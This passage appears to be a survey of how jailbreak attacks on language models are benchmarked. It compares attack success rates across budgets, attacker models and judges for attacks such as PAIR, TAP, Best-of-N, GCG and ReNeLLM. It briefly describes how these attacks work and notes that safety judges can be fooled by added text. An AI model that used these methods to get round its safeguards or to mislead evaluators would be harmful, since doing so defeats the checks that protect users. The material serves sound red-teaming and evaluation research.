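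The two teams used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% aren't directly comparable, but Chu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. One of their 17 attacks, Generation Exploitation, repeats the plain question under 50 settings, with one answer under each. It scored 72% on Llama-2 by the same judge as the others, and only LAA scored higher. It beat 15 attacks that rewrote the question, including PAIR at 48% and TAP at 44%. Some of the 15, such as encoding the question in Base64, are fixed templates with nothing to revise, so they had far fewer than 50 tries.

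A temperature of 2.0 is also unusually high, and answers at that setting can become incoherent. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* describes a similar experiment at 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. The researchers sent 50 plain AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. None succeeded with one answer each, but with 100 answers each, at least one answer succeeded for 50% of the requests according to the strictest of three automatic judges, and for about 42% according to an informal review by one of the researchers. The rate was 100% according to the loosest judge, which only checks for refusal phrases.

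Under the same strict judge, PAIR scored 8% on these 50 goals with up to nine answers per goal. The plain requests had about eleven times as many tries, so this doesn't show that PAIR is worse than repeating the question. It does show that a score of zero from a single round of testing can mean little. The paper suggests that safety training may make harmful answers rare without making them impossible, but it leaves open how much of the increase comes from garbled text that happens to pass the judge.

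Both papers recommend giving the unmodified request the same number of tries as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest Best-of-N as a tougher baseline, since it also randomly changes the wording each time.

### Goals that aren't really harmful

The rates in Chu and colleagues' study are also high because the models answered many of the questions without a jailbreak. Llama-2 answered 31% of the plain questions on the first try and Vicuna answered 52%, whereas Llama-2 answered none of the 50 AdvBench requests. Either the models are unsafe in ways that AdvBench misses, or many of the study's 160 questions aren't harmful.

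Chu and colleagues based their questions on the usage policies of five companies, with ten questions for each of 16 categories of violation. Two people checked that every question fit its category. Averaged over the nine models, questions asked without an attack succeeded 3% of the time in the category for illegal activities and 94% of the time in the one for failing to disclose the use of AI. Six categories had rates of 78% or more and accounted for nearly four-fifths of these successes, while the other ten averaged about 15%.

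Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten questions in one of the six, political activities, with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that answering one question would clearly violate the policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly be acceptable. Many of the questions only ask whether the model can do something, such as write campaign material. Llama-3 replied to some of them by requesting more details and to others with advice too general to be of much use. Some of the adult-content questions, including one about how subscriptions to adult websites work, are no more harmful.

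Chu and colleagues also noticed that these categories seem less harmful. They suggest that human raters paid less attention to these categories during safety training, or that the companies chose to favor usefulness there. On either explanation, the models are breaking a written policy, and the high rates are real failures. That may be true for some questions, but the policy allows others, and a high ASR on those means only that the model answers ordinary questions.

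Harmless goals can also hide an attack's effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, the plain questions succeeded 39% of the time, while the attacks averaged 26%. An attack could therefore score 30% on this test and still be worse than no attack. Chu and colleagues think the attacks did worse because the model had learned to refuse prompts that look like jailbreaks, whatever they ask for.

For the same reason, differences between categories are hard to interpret. Chu and colleagues point out that political questions had some of the highest success rates on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI prohibits political campaigning. But nobody had checked that the questions in different categories were equally difficult, so the difference may come from the questions rather than the models' safeguards.

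### How precise is a rate from 100 goals?

Even a well-designed test covers only a sample of possible goals, so its ASR has a margin of error. A standard way to calculate it is the Wilson interval. If $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate on *n* goals and *z* is 1.96, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

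PAIR's 2024 results on JailbreakBench give a sense of the size.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 48 successes in 100 (GPT-4) | 48% | 38% to 58% |
| 73 successes in 100 (Gemini-Pro) | 73% | 64% to 81% |
| 0 successes in 100 | 0% | 0% to 4% |

The intervals for GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro don't overlap, so the choice of goals is unlikely to explain the whole difference. GPT-4's 48% and GPT-3.5's 51% are far too close to rank the two models. With 50 goals the intervals are wider still, and the true rate behind PAIR's 62% on GPT-4 in 2023 could be anywhere from about 48% to 74%.

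The formula assumes that the goals are independent draws from the population of interest. AdvBench's near-duplicates violate that assumption, and counting repeated runs on a goal separately creates a similar problem. Monteuuis and colleagues ran every attack with five random seeds and counted each pair of prompt and seed as an observation. Five runs on one goal tend to succeed or fail together, so they contain less information than runs on five different goals, and the resulting intervals are too narrow.

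A narrow confidence interval also doesn't make a bad comparison valid. If Generation Exploitation had tested 10,000 goals, it would have measured the best-of-392 rate and the one-shot rate very precisely, but comparing them still wouldn't have shown which attack was better.

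## How does the attacker's budget change the ranking?

More tries raise the success rate of nearly every attack, but at different speeds. An attack that leads after five tries can therefore trail after a hundred, even with the same goals, target and judge. Tries are also only one of the things an attacker spends:

- calls to the target, the attacker model and the judge
- computation, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer
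- money, which *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates as the price per attempt times the number of prompts tried times the attempts at each
- human effort, such as designing a template

Attacks use human work and model calls in very different proportions. DeepInception needs no calls to an attacker model, but a person had to write its template. PAIR takes little human work per goal, but it uses an attacker call and a judge call for nearly every target call.

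### Success within a limit on target calls

In *Fair ASR*, He and colleagues give every attack the same limit on target calls, *B*. Their main measure, ASR@*B*, is the best-of-K rate with *K* set to *B*. Refusals, answers from a warm-up phase and each answer in a batch all count toward the limit. The attack on a goal stops at its first success. If $c_i(B)$ is the number of calls it used on goal *i*, or *B* if it never succeeded, the average target calls (ATC) are

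$$\text{ATC}_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(B)$$

Plotting the ASR at every limit from 1 to *B* gives a curve of success against budget. The average target calls can be calculated from the same curve, because an attack makes another call only on the goals it hasn't yet solved:

$$\text{ATC}_B = \sum_{b=0}^{B-1} (1 - \text{ASR@}b), \qquad \text{ASR@}0 = 0$$

*TRACE* (2026), a paper on multi-turn attacks, calculates the expected cost of one success by dividing the average spending per goal by the attack success rate (ASR). Unlike PAIR's "queries per success", this average includes goals where the attack failed.

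### Eleven attacks with up to 100 target calls

He and colleagues tested 11 attacks on the 200 standard HarmBench goals. The five targets were two sizes of Llama 3.1, two sizes of gpt-oss (OpenAI's open-weight model) and GPT-4o, all at temperature 0. Meta's LlamaGuard4 classifier was the judge, and Qwen2.5-7B was the attacker model for the attacks that needed one.

| Attack | Most target calls | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | Average ASR, five targets | Average target calls |
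|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 100 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 3.9 |
| CodeAttack | 8 | 95.5% | 83.5% | 89.0% | 90.7% | – |
| CipherChat | 5 | 84.5% | 76.5% | 96.0% | 88.5% | – |
| Best-of-N | 100 | 96.0% | 71.0% | 54.5% | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| TAP | 100 | 91.5% | 22.5% | 85.0% | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 100 | 96.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% | 65.9% | 48.8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 100 | 92.0% | 16.0% | 72.5% | 61.7% | 51.2 |
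| PAIR | 100 | 79.5% | 30.5% | 78.5% | 60.8% | 47.8 |
| GPTFuzzer | 100 | 78.5% | 15.5% | 15.0% | 43.7% | 62.4 |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 29.5% | 11.0% | 29.5% | 27.7% | 80.4 |
| DeepInception | 8 | 56.5% | 0.0% | 34.0% | 24.1% | – |

CodeAttack, CipherChat and DeepInception benefit less from extra attempts because they use a fixed set of templates or encodings. At temperature 0, resending the same prompt should produce the same answer.

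On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP had a higher success rate than Best-of-N after five calls (60.5% vs. 43.5%) but a lower one after 100 (91.5% vs. 96.0%). Best-of-N randomly changes the request's letters and capitalization, and each try is independent of the others, so its hundredth try on a given goal is as likely to work as its first. TAP filters and refines its prompts, which probably explains its faster start, but it can use many calls developing an approach that doesn't work.

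The final difference is only nine goals out of 200, but the same reversal also appears on the 100 goals of JailbreakBench. The table gives the average ASR across the same five targets.

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 50 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 71.6% |
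| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 68.8% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 65.4% | 77.2% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 47.8% | 54.4% |

Among the eight attacks without fixed templates, PAIR ranked last after one call, third after five and sixth after 100. He and colleagues allowed it 100 iterations, apparently in one long stream instead of the many short ones that Chao and colleagues recommended. This may partly explain its slow progress after ten calls.

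The second test also shows that most of PAIR's final lead over DeepInception came from its last 90 or so calls. DeepInception's eight templates averaged 31.4% on JailbreakBench, between PAIR's rates after five and ten calls, so the two attacks did about equally well with a similar number of calls.

ReNeLLM's lead depends on the target model. In another experiment, He and colleagues limited attacks to 20 calls and used GPT-4o as the judge. ReNeLLM still scored 96% and 83% on the two gpt-oss models, but it averaged only 35.3% on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On those three, TAP averaged 35.0% and Best-of-N averaged 7.0%.

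The success rates of multi-turn attacks also depend on the attacker's budget. In *MT-JailBench*, the success rates of several such attacks fell substantially when fewer interactions were allowed.

### ReNeLLM's attacker calls

ReNeLLM uses few target calls because it rewrites and checks each prompt before sending it to the target. After each rewrite, a separate safety model checks whether the new text is still a harmful request. If it isn't, the attacker model tries again, up to ten times in the version by He et al. A single target call can therefore follow many attacker calls.

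The next table shows how many target calls an attack needed to reach a given ASR on Llama-3.1-8B with the JailbreakBench goals, and how many attacker calls it had used per goal by then.

| Attack | Target calls for 60% | Attacker calls for 60% | Target calls for 90% | Attacker calls for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 | 4 | 30.3 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 | 89 | 58.5 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 | 82 | 20.0 |
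| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 | not reached | – |

PAIR needed 13 times as many target calls as ReNeLLM to reach a 60% success rate, but less than half as many attacker calls. The attacker calls don't include the safety model's checks, so ReNeLLM needs more calls in total than are counted here.

The difference isn't always this large. On Llama-3.1-70B, with HarmBench goals and Mistral-7B as the attacker model, ReNeLLM and PAIR both reached a 60% success rate with about 3.8 attacker calls per goal. ReNeLLM needed one target call, while PAIR needed seven.

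ReNeLLM's check of the rewritten request may not be worth the extra attacker calls. He et al. built an attack that rewrites the request once and doesn't check the result. Adding ReNeLLM's check to this attack raised the average number of attacker calls from 7.0 to 19.0 and lowered the ASR from 81.0% to 77.6%.

### Should a budget count calls or computation?

He and colleagues give three reasons to use calls to the target model as the main budget. Every black-box attack makes these calls, but only some attacks use an attacker model. Providers limit them, and repeated harmful requests can get an account suspended. Researchers can also count them exactly, while the computation behind a closed model's answer is usually unknown. Luo and Han also give each attack the same number of target calls, citing the cost of access and the risk of detection.

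But two attacks can make the same number of calls and require very different amounts of computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring computation instead. It borrows the work factor from computer security, where a system's strength is the effort it takes to break it. A defense can then be useful if it makes attacks require more computation than an attacker has, even if it can't make them impossible.

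The paper's estimates use the standard approximation that a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. They include the computation for the target's answers, the judge and any attacker model. GCG also calculates gradients and tests 128 candidate strings at every step. With the typical lengths in the paper, the search in one GCG step takes roughly 50 times as much computation as generating one answer.

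Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG, PAIR and JailBroken for up to ten steps per goal. JailBroken is a template attack that picks at random from eight known disguises. The table shows the results on HarmBench for two open-weight models. Computation is the average number of operations per goal, in trillions, by the time the ASR reaches 50%.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B: ASR after 10 steps | Qwen2.5-7B: computation for 50% | Tulu 3 8B (DPO): ASR after 10 steps | Tulu 3 8B (DPO): computation for 50% |
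|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailBroken | 94% | 22.8 | 67% | 40.9 |
| PAIR | 97% | 38.9 | 75% | 79.9 |
| GCG | 73% | 399.7 | 52% | 521.2 |

PAIR had the highest ASR after ten steps on both models, but JailBroken reached 50% with about half the computation. Which attack is better therefore depends on how the budget is measured as well as its size. GCG used by far the most computation, although ten steps is a small fraction of the 500 it was given in the PAIR paper.

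The attacker's budget can also change which target model is more robust. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. Against PAIR, the original was more robust when the attacker had little computation, but the safety-trained version was more robust at larger budgets. After ten steps, PAIR had succeeded on 98% of goals with the original and 75% with the safety-trained version. GCG gave the opposite result, with a success rate of 36% on the original and 67% on the safety-trained version.

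*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) also compares attacks by the computation they use. It covers optimization like GCG's, refinement by a language model, repeated sampling, and genetic search, which combines and mutates prompts. Success rose quickly with added computation, then leveled off. The methods based on prompting tended to be the most efficient, which agrees with Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests, where PAIR and JailBroken needed little computation. Misinformation goals were usually easier to achieve than other kinds.

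Computation is an imperfect measure of an attacker's effort. *Risk Under Pressure* reports that reaching a 50% ASR with GCG took 20 times as much computation on Qwen2.5-7B as on the 0.5B version. Some of that increase would occur even if the attack needed no extra steps, because each run of the larger model takes about 14 times as much computation. The fall in GCG's ASR from 99% to 73% is clearer evidence that the larger model was harder to jailbreak.

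The judge can also account for much of the total computation. In the same experiments, it typically read about 2,000 tokens per answer, while the target wrote 180 to 320. With an 8B target and an 8B judge, evaluating an answer therefore took roughly eight times as much computation as writing it. A real attacker could avoid most of that computation by reading the answers instead.

Templates have the opposite problem because they mainly require human work. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as an attack that uses no computation. It adds that such prompts may stop working once developers patch newer models. Counting target calls also leaves out the work of designing a template, which favors CodeAttack and DeepInception in He and colleagues' comparison.

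For a closed commercial model, the number of target calls is the better main measure of budget, because the provider can limit those calls and outsiders can count them. The number of attacker calls should be reported too, or a method like ReNeLLM will seem to need fewer resources than it does. Computation is a more informative measure when attackers run an open-weight model on their own hardware, where nobody limits the calls.

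### Best-of-N with thousands of tries

A limit of 100 calls is small for an attacker who can automate the process. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried up to 10,000 variations of each of 159 HarmBench requests and reviewed the apparent successes by hand. As the number of tries increased from 100 to 10,000, the ASR rose from 50% to 89% on GPT-4o and from 41% to 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

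Best-of-N's random changes to the prompt helped far more than repetition alone. With 500 tries, its ASR on GPT-4o was 56%, which was 22 times the rate from repeating the plain request 500 times. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, its ASR was 3.5 times the rate from repetition. But when resent, the successful prompts produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time.

Testing thousands of tries on every goal is expensive. SABER, the method Feng and colleagues developed with their Beta model, predicts the result from a much smaller sample:

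1. Make *n* independent tries at each goal, such as 100, and count the successes.
2. Find the values of α and β that best explain how those counts vary across goals.
3. Use α to predict how quickly the remaining goals will fall as the number of tries grows.

Under the Beta model, the expected share of goals still unsolved after *N* tries is

$$1 - \text{ASR@}N = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

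where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. Dividing this expression by the same expression for *n* tries removes the constant in front and gives the version that usually worked best:

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - (1 - \text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

For example, suppose an attack succeeds on 80% of goals within 100 tries and α is 0.4. The prediction for 1,000 tries is

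$$1 - 0.20 \times (0.1)^{0.4} \approx 92\%$$

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 12 combinations of attack, target and judge. From 100 tries per goal, it predicted the ASR at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes that each goal's true success rate equals its observed rate, was off by 12.04 points. That method underestimates the risk because it treats a goal with no success in 100 tries as impossible, even if the true chance is one in 500.

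Their data contain another reversal. On GPT-4.1-mini, Best-of-N started behind ADV-LLM, an attack that uses a trained model to generate suffixes, but overtook it by 15 tries. At 1,000 tries, one of the two judges scored Best-of-N at 92.6% and ADV-LLM at 75.2%.

SABER assumes that tries are independent, so it doesn't directly apply to PAIR or TAP, where earlier answers shape later prompts. Its α is also specific to one combination of goals, attack, target and judge, so changing any of them requires a new estimate.

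In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the formula at very large budgets. SABER uses the same α at every budget, whereas in Biroli's model the corresponding exponent grows slowly with *N*. If Biroli is right, SABER will tend to underestimate success as it extrapolates to larger budgets. Feng and colleagues' own results give this some support, since nine of the 12 predictions were too low and two too high, though most of the errors were small.

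Biroli's model predicted results at 10,000 tries from data on at most 100 prompt variations per goal. Most of the evidence comes from small open-weight models and a white-box attack that adds noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, so it is weaker evidence about ordinary Best-of-N on a large commercial model.

### A more capable attacker

A better attacker model can also achieve more with the same number of calls, as Panfilov and colleagues found when they tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They used PAIR, TAP, the multi-turn attack Crescendo, and PAP, which uses persuasion techniques. Each attack had up to 25 tries at each of 50 HarmBench goals.

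From the highest ASR for each pair, the researchers fitted curves that predict success from the capability gap between the two models. If *a* is the attacker's MMLU-Pro score and *t* the target's, both as fractions, the gap is

$$\delta = \log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

A positive gap means that the attacker is more capable. The median curve across the targets, leaving out the early Llama models that fit poorly, was

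$$\log\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}} = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79$$

By this formula, an attacker has an ASR of about 31% against an equally capable target. An attacker with a score of 62%, about the highest in the study, would succeed on about 71% of goals against a target with a score of 38%. If the scores were reversed, the ASR would be about 8%.

A target can become easier to jailbreak without changing, as stronger attacker models become available. A low ASR from an old attacker model may therefore be a poor guide to current risk.

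The curve describes a correlation, and MMLU-Pro doesn't measure safety training. Four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than their MMLU-Pro scores predicted, perhaps because their developers had trained them more heavily to refuse. Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores on social science questions than with their scores on science and engineering questions. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that skill at persuasion may matter, but they didn't test this directly.

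Even two attacker models of the same size can produce different rankings. When He and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B with Mistral-7B as the attacker model on JailbreakBench, PAIR's average ASR rose from 54.4% to 62.6% and Rainbow Teaming's fell from 77.2% to 66.4%. The change moved Rainbow Teaming from ahead of TAP to behind it.

A better judge inside the attack made less difference. Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two fixed attacker models and varied the judge that gave them feedback, while a separate judge decided the final results. A stronger feedback judge was better at picking the most promising prompt, which raised the success rate when only that prompt counted. The success rate hardly changed when all 25 tries counted. An attacker who can check every answer afterward may therefore gain more by spending money on the attacker model than on the feedback judge.

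## How much does the judge change the result?

The judge that scores the final answers can affect the success rate far more than the judge that guides the attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the same attack had a success rate of 96.0% with one judge and 2.7% with another.

### Five kinds of judge

Researchers mostly use five kinds of judge:

- **Refusal keywords.** A program counts an answer as a success if it contains none of the phrases on a list of common refusals.
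- **Trained classifiers.** Developers fine-tune a model to label answers. Llama Guard and the HarmBench classifier are examples.
- **Prompted language models.** A general model such as GPT-4 receives the goal and the answer, and replies with a yes or no or a single score.
- **Rubrics.** A prompted model rates several features of the answer separately, and a formula combines the ratings.
- **People.** Human labels usually serve as the reference for testing the other four, but they are slow and expensive to collect.

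Keyword matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it only detects refusals that contain phrases on its list. In an example from *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026), a model received a request for an advertisement encouraging children to eat laundry detergent, but warned parents about the danger instead. The warning contained none of the listed phrases, so the keyword rule counted it as a jailbreak.

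Human labelers don't all apply the same standard either. The labelers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work. Other researchers ask whether the answer would help an attacker. A judge can therefore agree closely with one group of labelers and poorly with another.

### The StrongREJECT rubric

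The best-known rubric comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They had tried to reproduce a published result in which translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 in 43% of cases. When they read the full answers, they found that most were vacuous or incoherent. They wanted a score that would be high only if the model was both willing and able to help.

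Their judge model decides whether the answer is a refusal (1 for yes, 0 for no), then rates how specific and how convincing it is. Both ratings run from 1 to 5 and are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

For example, an answer rated 3 for specific and 4 for convincing has rescaled ratings of 0.5 and 0.75, so it scores 0.625. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales. To turn the scores into an ASR, a researcher also has to choose a threshold. Davis and colleagues used 0.5, while Ha and colleagues used 0.25 in their M2S experiments.

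Souly and colleagues compared their rubric with older judges on 1,361 answers produced by 17 jailbreaks. Five people rated each answer, and their median rating was the reference. The table shows how far each judge's average score was above or below the human average, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also shows how well each judge ranked the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5, where 1 means the same order as the human ratings and −1 means the reverse order.

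| Judge | Average difference from people | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| PAIR's scoring prompt | +0.152 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | 0.846 |

Keyword matching greatly overstated success and also tended to rank worse jailbreaks above better ones. Souly and colleagues suspected that the prompts most likely to prevent a refusal also make models less capable. To test this, they sent jailbreak prompts to Dolphin, a model without safety training that rarely refuses. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to get worse answers from Dolphin. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on harmless exam questions. PAIR was one of the few attacks that still produced useful answers.

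The rubric's high agreement with people is partly due to the design of the test. Souly and colleagues built the rubric to measure how useful an answer is to an attacker, and compared it with human ratings of the same quality. PAIR's prompt is instead written to judge whether an answer violates ethical, legal or safety guidelines.

### PAIR's test of six judges

Before the 2024 PAIR experiments, Chao and colleagues tested six possible judges on 100 prompt-answer pairs based on AdvBench, about half of which were jailbreaks. Three experts labeled every pair, with about 95% agreement, and their majority vote was the reference.

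| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positive rate | Share of real jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition (TDC) | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Refusal keywords | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| BERT classifier | 66% | 4% | 74% |

GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, but Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard. They cared more about not counting harmless answers as jailbreaks than about catching every real one, and they wanted an open-weight judge so that others could reproduce the results. They write that Llama Guard had the lowest false positive rate, but the BERT classifier's was lower and GPT-4-Turbo's was the same. Llama Guard is still a reasonable choice, since the BERT classifier missed about three-quarters of the jailbreaks.

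A judge that misses 47% of real jailbreaks would roughly halve the measured ASR of an attack that gets one answer per goal. The effect on PAIR is smaller because PAIR keeps searching after the judge misses a jailbreak, and the judge may detect a later one. This helps explain how PAIR could still score 88% on Vicuna.

The 7% false positive rate also can't apply to every target. PAIR failed on all 100 goals with Claude 2, using up to 90 calls on each, so Llama Guard judged as many as 9,000 answers without marking any as a jailbreak. At a rate of 7%, it would have marked about 630 of 9,000. Most of Claude's answers were probably plain refusals, which are easier to judge than the failed answers in the 100-item test.

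For JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues tested judges on 200 jailbreak prompts and answers and 100 harmless examples. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged so many of the harmless examples that its overall false positive rate was 26.8%. They chose a prompted Llama-3-70B as their judge instead because it performed about as well as GPT-4 and had a relatively low false positive rate.

### Eight attacks under three judges

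*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how much the judge can change a comparison of attacks. The researchers ran eight attacks on 50 AdvBench goals, with Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B as targets. They scored the results separately with refusal keywords, the trained classifier from the Generation Exploitation paper, and Qwen3-30B using the StrongREJECT rubric with a threshold of 0.5. The table gives the average ASR across the three targets.

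| Attack | Refusal keywords | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context attack | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| Plain request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

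The translation attack translates each goal into four languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translates the answers back into English. It ranked first of the eight attacks under two judges and last under the third. The researchers examined the selected answers from Vicuna and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. These answers repeat the request's harmful wording without refusing, which may be why they also passed the classifier so often.

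PAIR ranked second under the keyword judge and the classifier but sixth under the rubric. The target most vulnerable to PAIR also differed between judges.

| Judge | PAIR on Llama-2 | PAIR on Vicuna | PAIR on Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | 88% | 96% | 90% |
| Trained classifier | 60% | 44% | 34% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 8% | 34% | 20% |

Llama-2 was the easiest of the three models for PAIR to jailbreak when responses were scored with the classifier, but the hardest when they were scored with the rubric. Averaged over all eight attacks, though, Vicuna was the most vulnerable under every judge.

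The rubric isn't always the strictest judge. It accepted 56 of the 150 DeepInception results, while the classifier rejected all of them. The classifier's training data were pairs of ordinary answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, so it may not recognize harmful content inside a story. The rubric may also have been too lenient with the stories. Deciding which judge was wrong would require human labels, which the researchers didn't collect. In the original DeepInception paper, human raters scored the answers lower than GPT-4 did, but that was a different judge with its own scale.

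Two details of the setup complicate the comparison. When an attack produced several answers to a goal, the keyword rule counted the goal as a success if any answer passed, and the rubric used the highest-scoring answer. The classifier received only one answer, picked by a separate model, so some of its low rates could come from poor selection. Qwen3-30B, the rubric judge, also wrote the persuasive prompts for PAP and guided PAIR's search, so it wasn't independent of those two attacks.

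The threshold probably mattered little. Qwen3-30B's average scores were almost the same as its ASRs; for PAIR on Vicuna, the average score was 0.3275 and the ASR was 34%. The judge must therefore have given most answers a score of zero or close to 1, so the graded rubric worked much like a yes-or-no test.

The researchers also kept the rubric fixed and changed how they ran the attacks. On Vicuna, DeepInception's success rate rose from 32% to 66% when it got five answers per goal instead of one. The rate for Rewriting, which repeatedly rephrases the request, fell from 64% to 16% when it got one search of up to five rounds instead of five such searches. DeepInception went from 32 points behind to 50 points ahead. Both the number of answers and the way of searching changed, so these results can't show how much each contributed.

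The choice of judge also changed how dangerous simple repetition appeared. In the earlier example, where Llama-2 answered each plain request 100 times, the success rate was 50% by the rubric, 80% by the classifier and 100% by keywords. Some of the answers counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. The informal review agreed most closely with the rubric, so about half of the keyword rule's successes seem to be errors.

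### Testing judges against human labels

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges on 596 answers from HarmBench's validation set, each labeled by three people. One judge was the HarmBench classifier. The other three were small general models given a short prompt to judge whether the answer complied with the harmful request.

The table gives each judge's precision (the share of answers it marked as harmful that really were) and its recall (the true positive rate). The last column, calculated from Gao's results, shows the share of all 596 answers that each judge marked as harmful. People marked 45% of them as harmful.

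| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share marked as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The measured success rate on the same answers ranges from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. The two Qwen judges were usually right when they marked an answer as harmful, but they missed most of the harmful ones, so high precision alone doesn't make a judge accurate. Gao didn't tune the judges' prompts, and better wording might have raised recall. The dataset may also favor the HarmBench classifier, because HarmBench's developers built the dataset to validate that classifier. Judges can also be manipulated with added text that changes the verdict without making the answer less harmful.

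Larger prompted judges did much better in another comparison. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judging methods on two sets of human-labeled answers. The five methods that need a general language model all used the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The sixth was the HarmBench classifier.

JADES was the most accurate method. It divides a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the answer covers each one. On the first set of 400 answers, JADES agreed with people 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. JailbreakBench's judging prompt, which asks for a single overall verdict, did worse. It used the same language model as JADES and StrongREJECT, so the difference comes from the method, and breaking the judgment into smaller parts seems to help.

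The second set is a harder test because it leaves out explicit refusals. It contains 330 answers by GPT-4o mini to prompts from eight attacks, including PAIR, DeepInception and DRA. People labeled only 73 of the answers (22%) as successful, but a judge that looked only for refusals would have counted nearly all 330 as successes. JADES was again the most accurate at 95.2%, followed by StrongREJECT at 93.0%.

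JailbreakBench's prompt was 85.5% accurate on the second set, but a judge that marked no answers as jailbreaks would have been 78% accurate. Only 64.7% of the answers the prompt marked as jailbreaks were real ones, so accuracy can be high even when about a third of the reported successes are wrong.

The JADES team also created the first dataset, and the team for JailMeter, another of the six methods, created the second. Each dataset may reflect its creators' idea of a successful jailbreak, so JADES's lead on the JailMeter team's dataset is the stronger evidence for JADES.

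By contrast, *A Coin Flip for Safety* concludes that judges perform only slightly better than chance. It tested four trained judges on four open-weight models' answers to plain requests and to attacks using PAIR, Best-of-N, GCG and a version of GCG that optimizes for a judge's score. Human labelers rated 1,437 of 6,642 answers harmful. On a balanced subset, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy on plain requests ranged from 45% with Llama-3.1-8B to 58% with Gemma-27B.

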